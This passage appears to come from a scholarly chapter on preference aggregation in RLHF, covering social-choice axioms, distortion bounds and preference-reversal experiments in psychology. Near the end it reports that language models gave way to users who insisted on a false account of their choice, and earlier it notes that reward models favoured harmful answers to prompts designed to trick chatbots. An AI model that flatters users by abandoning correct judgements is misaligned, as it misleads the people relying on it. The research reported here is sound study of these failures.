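Preference learning minimises the average error over a population, and that average can improve even when predictions for some people get much worse. Suppose a listings site mispredicts 10% of every user's choices, and a new model mispredicts 7% for most users but 60% for the other 5% of users. The average error falls to about 9.7%, so the engineers would count the new model as an improvement. Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that minimising average error in social decisions may sacrifice an ethnic minority for the benefit of a larger group. MCDA limits this problem because its models are meant to represent only the client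 or group that the analyst works for.

A model can learn to predict the minority's choices separately if it has information that distinguishes the minority from everyone else. A standard reward model for a chatbot receives only the prompt and the answer, so its training merges all the annotators' judgements into one score per answer.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose the site has to show everyone the same flat at the top of the page. Of its users, 60% rank the flats A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of users who prefer the flat in each row to the flat in each column.

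| | over A | over B | over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Users choose A over each of the other flats 60% of the time. But a single Bradley–Terry model, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, ranks B first. It predicts that users choose B over A 58% of the time, when they actually do so only 40% of the time. The model gives each flat one score, so raising B's score to fit its perfect record against C also raises it relative to A's.

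Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. A pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an option to another, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give every option any score. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the count as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work.

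The model therefore has the known weaknesses of Borda's rule, including that voters can gain by lying. If just over a third of the users who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A comes first.

The result also depends on which options people compare. C affects whether A or B comes first, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. A comes first if the site draws flats for comparison unevenly, so that C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. A also comes first if three more flats just like it come on to the market, because C is then one flat in six. AHP had a similar problem with copies. The problem matters more for chatbots, because a language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as near.

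In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found this sensitivity in real survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. Averaging over all respondents ranked "not at all likely" highest. A modest change in how often each answer served as a comparison changed the Borda winner.

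Even how the data are prepared can decide the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority label for each pair before they fit the model, and treat the other labels as noise. In the example of the flats, this puts A first, because a majority prefers A in both of its comparisons.

### When the compromise is right

B is a reasonable choice if each step down a ranking lowers satisfaction by the same amount for everyone. If each user gets 2 points of satisfaction from her first choice, 1 from her second and 0 from her last, the averages are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which match the totals in the table.

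Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking also matches average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition suits annotators who broadly agree and sometimes make mistakes, but not people who disagree about particular options, such as the users of the paper's hypothetical chatbot for college admissions advice. Most of these users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly, but their comparisons count no more than anyone else's, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

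These comparisons record which option someone prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the 60% value A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8. The rankings are the same as before, but A now averages 9.2 and B only 6.4. It is impossible to tell this population from the one in which B was best using the rankings alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

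Borda's rule is therefore easiest to defend when everyone must share one option and avoiding strong objections matters more than satisfying a majority. A is the last choice of 40%, and B is nobody's. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broadly acceptable options, and report the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average utility than medium ones, but the Borda count chooses medium. I can't see what this compromise achieves when each user reads their summary alone.

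### When everyone agrees and loses

Voting theorists test rules against axioms, conditions that any fair rule should meet. Two have dominated the work on reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks the preferred option higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs of options form a ranking, the result is that ranking.

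The pooled model of the flats breaks the second axiom because it doesn't reproduce the ranking A, B, C formed by the majority verdicts. It respects the first axiom because it keeps B above C. A Bradley–Terry model that can score every option freely always respects the first axiom, but a real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the answers so that it can score answers nobody has compared.

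*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that both axioms can then fail. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that each person ranks answers by the same features with their own weights, and that the data contain everyone's comparison of every pair of answers. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

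In their counterexample, three answers have lengths of 2, 1 and 0 and politeness scores of 1, 1 and 0. The larger group of annotators values length and politeness equally and ranks the answers in that order. The smaller group wants short answers and ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting model gives the three answers evenly spaced scores, which these features allow only if politeness gets no weight. Adding a near copy of each answer barely changes the fit. The copy of the third answer is slightly shorter than the original and more polite by twice that amount, so both groups prefer it. But the model rewards length and almost ignores politeness, so it ranks the copy below the original.

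Thousands of annotators rarely agree completely. Some developers collect comparisons under a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each principle then counts as a voter. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that complete agreement is more likely in this case. An answer that is better than another on every principle could still get a lower reward.

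More flexible reward models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each voter uses a weighted sum, but they let the reward model be a polynomial of any fixed degree, and find that Pareto optimality can still fail. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on their parameters. When the reward model is a weighted sum, Pareto optimality does hold in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are always the same distance apart. Majority consistency can fail even there. Ordinary data sets don't meet these conditions, but the Pareto result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which answers people compare.

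They could also change the rule. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does. The impossibility theorems show that violations can occur but don't establish how often they do in practice.

### How much satisfaction pooling can cost

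Since comparisons don't fully reveal how strongly people feel, any method that relies on them can miss the option with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model with the same precision β, and that the number of users is unlimited. They consider one prompt at a time. If each user makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

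(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. When β is 5, some populations could have been about two and a half times as satisfied on average.

The loss grows as people choose more reliably, because inconsistency in their choices shows how strong their preferences are. Someone who takes A over B 55% of the time barely prefers it, while someone who takes it 95% of the time prefers it strongly. If someone always takes the better option, we learn only which one is better.

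Nash learning, Munos and colleagues' method of training towards an unbeaten mixture of answers, achieves the lowest possible distortion. RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly twice the minimum, when nothing ties the trained model to its starting point. When the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no bound in terms of β if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. Direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

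A method with a better worst-case guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the flats example, Nash learning always chooses A because it beats both alternatives, but B would have satisfied people more if each step in a ranking is worth the same.

Nash learning also violates axioms that rival methods satisfy. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, show that when its penalty for departing from the starting model is small enough, gaining support can make an answer less likely. The order in which developers train on two batches of comparisons can also change the result. Direct preference optimisation has neither problem, but it violates two other axioms about what happens when another annotator joins. Holliday and colleagues set aside how a language model generalises between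 similar answers, so these faults come from the aggregation alone. They also measured how often violations occur and how large they are, using preferences from OpenAI's CoVal data set and real language models.

All these bounds apply to the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best of them to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Their method also needs only one comparison per user. The extended bound compares each group's result with the best single policy for that group. The method assumes that the developer names the groups in advance and knows which ones each user belongs to. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

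### Groups in structured elicitation

MCDA analysts also work with groups, but they know who the members are and can ask each of them to explain her answers. In the AHP, the analyst can combine the members' judgements by taking the geometric mean of their ratios for each pair of criteria, or work out each member's weights and then average the weights. The first method uses the geometric mean because an ordinary average of ratios can contradict itself. If one person says that cheapness matters four times as much as commute and another says the reverse, the ordinary average of 4 and 1/4 is about 2.1 whichever criterion comes first, so each would matter about twice as much as the other. The geometric mean is 1, which means the two criteria matter equally.

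The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose two friends plan to share a flat and care only about cheapness and commute. One says cheapness is nine times as important, and the other says commute is three times as important. For simplicity, we multiply each flat's original scores by the resulting weights and add the products.

| | Weight on cheapness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 0.90 | 75 | 45 | 60 |
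| Second friend | 0.25 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 60 |
| Combined judgements | 0.63 | 62 | 58 | 60 |
| Averaged weights | 0.575 | 59 | 61 | 60 |

Combining judgements gives them A, while averaging weights gives them B. Ernest Forman and Kirti Peniwati advised in 1998 that a group should combine judgements if its members mean to act as one, and priorities if they remain separate individuals. The friends can use this advice only if they know which describes them. Neither method picks C, which is worth 60 to both friends and which neither dislikes. If an analyst shows them the first two rows before averaging anything, they have a chance to notice this.

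Robust ordinal regression can postpone the averaging. In 2012 Greco and colleagues extended it to groups by working out each member's necessary preferences separately. The analyst can then list the pairs on which everyone must agree and the pairs on which some members' answers conflict. Suppose the first friend has said only that she prefers A to B, and the second only that she prefers B to A. If both use weighted sums of cheapness and commute, the first must rank the flats A, C, B and the second B, C, A, because C is exactly halfway between A and B on both criteria. They disagree about every pair, but both rank C second, so the analyst can suggest it as a compromise before either friend has stated a weight.

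These methods treat the group's members as given. Hüllermeier and Słowiński distinguish decision makers from stakeholders, the people the decision affects, and say that criteria should express the stakeholders' points of view. But the client who pays for the analysis usually chooses which stakeholders to consult, with the analyst's advice. If a council picks a site for a waste plant and invites no one who lives nearby, noise at night may never become a criterion. Its weight is then zero, and sensitivity analysis won't reveal the problem, because the analyst can only vary the weights of criteria on the list.

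An MCDA analyst can truthfully say that she modelled only the committee's preferences, but this offers limited protection to the people living nearby, whom the plant still affects. A pooled model of all the residents would at least include these neighbours' answers, although other residents' answers might outweigh them.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid a single pooled score. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a distribution of scores. In the flats example, A's distribution would be wide, because people rank it first or last, and B's would be narrow. Developers can then look more closely at divisive answers or choose cautiously, for example by comparing answers using a score near the bottom of each distribution.

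They tried this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. The better of two distributional models did so in 13%, when each answer was scored by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the pooled model. The test measured only the reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how chatbots trained with those models would behave.

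Another approach is to learn several reward functions and the share of people each one represents. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, require the shares to match the data: if 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward functions that rank A above B must have shares adding up to 60%. This needs no information about who gave which answer. For the flats, only one mix of rankings fits: 60% of people rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Other data can fit more than one mix. If every pair split evenly, half the people might rank the flats A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half might rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. A model can therefore match the observed disagreement and still misidentify the groups behind it.

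More answers from each person would help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose users split evenly between two options. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each option. If each person answers once, the totals are the same in both cases. If each person answers twice, independently, indifferent people will often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences rarely will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the form of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preference types. Shirali and colleagues also use pairs of answers from the same person to correct direct preference optimisation, though their correction is approximate.

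Group models need enough people in every group. Under Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the number of users required rises slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group makes up 1% of users, the sample must therefore be ten times as large as if it made up 10%. Training a separate model for every combination of traits would require even more people, since ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations.

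Personal models come closest to the aim of MCDA, but they have much less information than an analyst who can ask questions. Ten choices by one renter were too few to estimate the gap between two flats, and a chatbot's user may give even fewer. Researchers therefore usually assume that people differ along a few shared dimensions, so that a handful of comparisons is enough to place someone. A person whose tastes differ in some other way gets the wrong model, even though she would benefit most from a personal one. Experiments such as the kidney allocation study described later can test whether individual models predict better than pooled ones. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may reinforce what users already believe.

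### Who the annotators are

All these methods can represent only the people in the data. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. A random sample of 40 people has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. OpenAI also didn't choose its contractors at random. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that one of the company's four criteria was how well they agreed with its own researchers.

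Some research data sets cover many more people. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries and links those preferences to information about each person. A random sample of that size would include about 30 members of the 2% group, which is enough to notice them but hardly enough to train a model on. AI companies have also asked members of the public for their views, as described later.

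Whom the annotators represent also depends on their instructions. If a company gives them a rubric, they are applying its standards, and a disagreement between two of them may be an error. Pooling their answers is then a sensible way to estimate what the rubric implies, although the result represents the company's wishes more than the annotators'. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment data set, whose annotators were instead told to rely solely on their own opinions. Their disagreements are evidence about what people want, and averaging their answers loses that evidence. But the researchers recruited everyone through a data-labelling platform, so the opinions are those of people who do that kind of work.

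Removing unreliable annotators can change whose views the data represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.65 between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating, meaning that more consistent annotators tended to see more harm. A developer who drops the inconsistent annotators, or gives them less influence by fitting a separate precision for each person, will therefore tend to get a stricter reward model. That may be an improvement if the inconsistent annotators were careless. But if they found the cases hard because they saw merit in both sides, the developer has removed a point of view as well as noise.

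## Experiments on whether the question changes the answer

An annotator may contradict herself because she is careless, because she is torn between two views, or because the question was asked differently. Psychologists test for this last cause by keeping the options fixed and varying the question. If people have preferences before they are asked, and report them accurately, equivalent questions should produce the same ranking of the options. This principle, called procedure invariance, fails in many experiments.

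### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared two ways of asking people about gambles. In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

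If choices and prices express the same underlying value, the chosen bet should get the higher price. The students chose the safe bet about half the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Every time 127 of them had chosen the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot. They rated their preference just as strong when they reversed it as when they didn't, so they didn't see the two bets as nearly equal.

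The next table, calculated from the proportions in the paper, shows how often a choice conflicted with the later prices.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

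In the third experiment, each student went through the choices and the prices three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. A roulette wheel then settled the bets, and he kept his winnings. Six of the 14 students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more sometimes did.

Carelessness would also produce some reversals. To see whether it could explain all of them, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and reports the wrong preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. The chance of choosing the safe bet and pricing the long shot higher is then

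p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

since exactly one of the two answers must be a slip. With similar expressions for the other combinations, they could solve for p(1 − p), which came to 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is one half. At that value the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and they were far from it in every experiment.

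In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. If he stood by those answers, the experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 points poorer. The experimenters explained such inconsistencies to 11 of the 14 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

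*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, published by the same psychologists in 1973, reports a replication with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of the players who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), recounts that they worked from a list of thirteen objections, one of which was that psychologists had run the earlier studies and might have made people behave oddly. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Robert Reilly later put the money on a desk in front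 of each participant, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat but left a substantial number.

### Why choices and prices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win, since it is already in dollars, and then adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. The shortfall is greatest for the long shot, which has a large prize and poor odds. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the relative size of the prize had almost no effect on their choices. The size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

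If preference reversals happen because people state a price in the same units as the prize, they should be less common when the prize isn't money. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's pass to the local cinemas.

A reversal could also mean that someone's preferences go in a circle. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4. The experimenter asks her to choose between each bet and $5. If she takes $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safe bet over $5, she underpriced it. If she does neither, she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, which is a cycle. Only 10% of the reversals were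 cycles, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is inconsistent with the choice, and the experiment can't show which one reflects what she really wants.

The same gap appears without any gambling. In another experiment Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for saving more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the more important criterion when they choose between options than when they fill in a value to make them equal.

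Both tasks correspond to methods described earlier. A reward model learns from choices, while Morton's house buyer performs matching when the analyst raises the price of the cramped house until she no longer prefers it. Two researchers, one using choice and the other matching, could therefore study the same public, make no mistakes, and reach very different estimates of how much it would spend to save a life.

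### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already have. He limits this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and homes. The limit matters because even the reversal experiments rely on everyone already preferring more money to less. People seem to lack a settled view of how to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, or lives against public spending. That fits the moderate form of the constructive view.

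Constructed preferences may not last. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, but the changes had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second.

Some economists accept the reversals but reject the conclusion drawn from them. Plott set out their reply, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough incentive and practice, they arrive at considered choices that reflect those preferences. On this view, the students who reversed did so because they were new to pricing bets.

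Repeated auctions can test this, because people see the results of their bids and can try again. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, though pricing the bets individually, outside a market, gave different results. This is the best evidence for Plott's view. But *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* reports two experiments in which a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversal and further experience produced the opposite one. Its results support the explanation that people lower their bids after a bad outcome. Since the usual reversal comes mainly from overpricing the long shot, anything that lowers bids will remove it for a while, whether or not anyone is discovering a preference. If bids keep falling, people end up choosing the long shot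 but pricing the safe bet higher.

Other results count against Plott. In *Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation*, Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues (2011) found that people bidding for lotteries were more likely to reverse their preferences when they saw the market price after each round. Around 2000, Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted through repeated practice with real incentives.

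Even if Plott is right about markets, his conditions rarely hold when someone needs to elicit preferences. A renter signs a lease only every few years, so he gets little practice. An annotator compares hundreds of answers, but she loses nothing when she picks the worse one and may never learn that she did.

### Splitting a criterion

Slovic concludes that if a survey is going to shape people's values anyway, its designers should do so deliberately. He endorses a proposal to use multi-criteria methods to help people build a defensible judgement, instead of trying to uncover one they already hold. The proposal depends on how well these methods work, and experiments have found biases in them too.

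Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described with three, four, five or six criteria in all. Objectives got significantly more weight when they were split into more detailed criteria, even though the parts add up to the same thing and the total weight shouldn't change. This happened with several weighting techniques. Inferring the weights from judgements on whole options reduced the effect somewhat but did not remove it.

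One explanation is that people start by dividing the weight equally among the listed criteria and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a model on this idea. In a simple version, suppose the renter's real weights are 0.4 on cheapness, 0.4 on commute and 0.2 on size, but she moves only halfway from equal weights towards them. With three criteria, she gives size 0.27. If the analyst splits size into floor area and storage, which she values equally, she gives each 0.175, so the total weight on size rises to 0.35.

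| Flat | Size as one criterion | Size split in two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| B | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| C | 54.7 | 53.0 |

Each flat keeps its old size score on both new criteria, yet A overtakes C. Equal weights would give each half of size 0.25. The renter starts there and moves only halfway to her real weight of 0.1, so she states 0.175. An analyst who knew that she stops halfway could work back to 0.1. The model in the paper likewise estimates the bias and then corrects for it. The estimate is its weak point, because an analyst who meets a client once has little to base it on.

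Other researchers doubt that the bias is so uniform. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) argue that the earlier conclusions rested on averages over large groups, which don't describe what individuals do. They also show that weights based only on the order of importance can shift when the list changes. Suppose the renter gives three criteria 3, 2 and 1 points in order of importance, and would give four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1. If size comes last of three, it gets a sixth of the total. If it is then split into two criteria that both come last, they get three-tenths between them. But if size comes first of three, it gets half the total, and splitting it reduces its share to three-tenths if both parts rank below cheapness and commute. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting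 moved weights in either direction, and the results suggest that people's numbers mostly reflect rank order. An analyst therefore can't correct for splitting just by reducing the weight of every criterion that has sub-criteria.

### Changing the range

A criterion's weight also has to change with its range, as the renter's weights did when the analyst redrew the scales. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires.

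A partial adjustment can change how the renter's flats rank. With the correct new weights, C came second, ahead of A by 48 to 43. If she had moved only halfway from her old weights to the correct ones, A would have scored 51 and C 44, putting A second. B would still have come first, with 61, but if she had lost it to another tenant, she would have taken the wrong flat.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tried two remedies for the bias. Estimating the weights by regression left a smaller bias than asking directly for ratios of importance. They also tested whether weights were more trustworthy for the "intuitive" range, the natural range people may have in mind when they talk about importance, but these weights were no better than the others.

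Although indirect methods did better in these two experiments, models fitted to choices or ratings of whole options have a related problem. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compared five ways of measuring importance, including conjoint analysis, which infers weights from judgements on complete products. Adding levels within a criterion's range changed its conjoint weight about as much as tripling the range did, though only the change in range should affect the weight. Guhling (2026) also discusses evidence that splitting affects choices, with people giving an outcome more weight when a choice problem displays it in more pieces.

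Another bias comes from the criterion the analyst uses as a yardstick. In the trade-off procedure, she picks one criterion and asks how much of it the decision maker would give up for improvements on each of the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked these questions of 336 people choosing among flats on three criteria. They expected that using the most important criterion as the yardstick would raise the weights of the most and least important criteria and lower the weight of the middle one, and that using the least important would do the reverse. The choice of yardstick significantly affected the weights. Asking both sets of questions and combining the answers reduced the bias.

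Sun (2026), in the dissertation *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found a similar problem in bisection, where the analyst's first suggested value can distort the curve. Leaving out the suggestion reduced the distortion, and so did adding a second one to counter it. Sun also found that people's tendency to favour the option they already have affected the weights they gave, but the structured procedure greatly reduced its effect on the final decision.

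### Choices swapped in secret

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) changed the record of the answer, whereas the experiments described so far changed the question. It adapts a psychology design called choice blindness, in which people pick one of two photographs of faces and the experimenter then hands them the other. In the original study, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as an annotator would. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone, with a prompt to explain the choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading identifying it as the participant's choice. Participants objected on 18 of these trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

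One participant judged two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other explanation, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

Only 21% of the justifications drew on the answer Wu had swapped in. Another 35.5% were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". The answer the participant had originally chosen was no longer on the screen, but 34.5% of the justifications fitted it. These participants apparently remembered some of their reasons and either overlooked the mismatch or didn't bother to mention it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly said something was wrong, but nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

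The swaps alone don't establish Wu's suggestion that annotators' preferences are not the stable inner states that RLHF assumes. Someone who fails to notice a swap may remember the two answers poorly, or may not care much which one she picked. In either case, she could still have picked the better answer for a good reason a few seconds earlier. A real annotation system stores the label when the annotator clicks, and nobody replaces it afterwards, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Asking people to make the same comparison again would give better evidence, but Wu leaves this to future work. Although he reports that his participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, two people can disagree about an answer while each holds a settled view.

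Replacing annotators with language models creates its own problems. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now far from the strongest. Nine almost never agreed when calmly told that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. But when a user insisted that the rejected answer was better, the typical model agreed 91% of the time.

### How much bad labels matter

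In a separate experiment, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released, then trained reward models on the result. He measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between the better and worse answers in a test set. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters, while the larger model, with 2 billion, needed 33% for the same drop. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better answer scores higher, hardly changed when few labels were swapped. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

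The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose annotators prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, which implies a margin of 2.2 between their scores. After random swaps of 16% of the labels, that answer wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the margin falls to 1.2. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. A smaller margin is not always harmful either. If every score shrinks by half, a developer can restore the old behaviour by halving the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

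Changes in the order of the answers are more serious, and they may not show up in accuracy either. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained without swapped labels. Some of these changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so their effects on overall accuracy largely cancelled out.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half the labels randomly swapped, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random, but the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. Both results were inevitable, because randomly swapping half the labels removes all the information in them, and the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. A developer who watched only those scores would see nothing wrong.

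The most worrying result is that swapped labels do more damage when the two answers are close. Wu swapped 30% of the labels again, but this time chose the pairs whose answers had the most similar scores. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models. In the smaller one, it changed the verdict on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as randomly swapping half the labels did. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest differences changed only 23%. Wu links this to choice blindness, because the language models he tested accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak. He didn't test whether that holds for people. His procedure also reversed every close pair, whereas an annotator who can't tell two answers apart will pick each about half the time. To do the damage Wu found, annotators would have to choose the worse answer consistently, as they might if they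 all favoured the longer one.

Preference learning is most exposed to errors that come from how the options are presented. In a classic experiment that Wu recounts, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Shuffling the positions fixes this problem. Differences between how people choose among options and how they price them are harder to correct for, because somebody first has to decide whether the choices or the prices show what people want.

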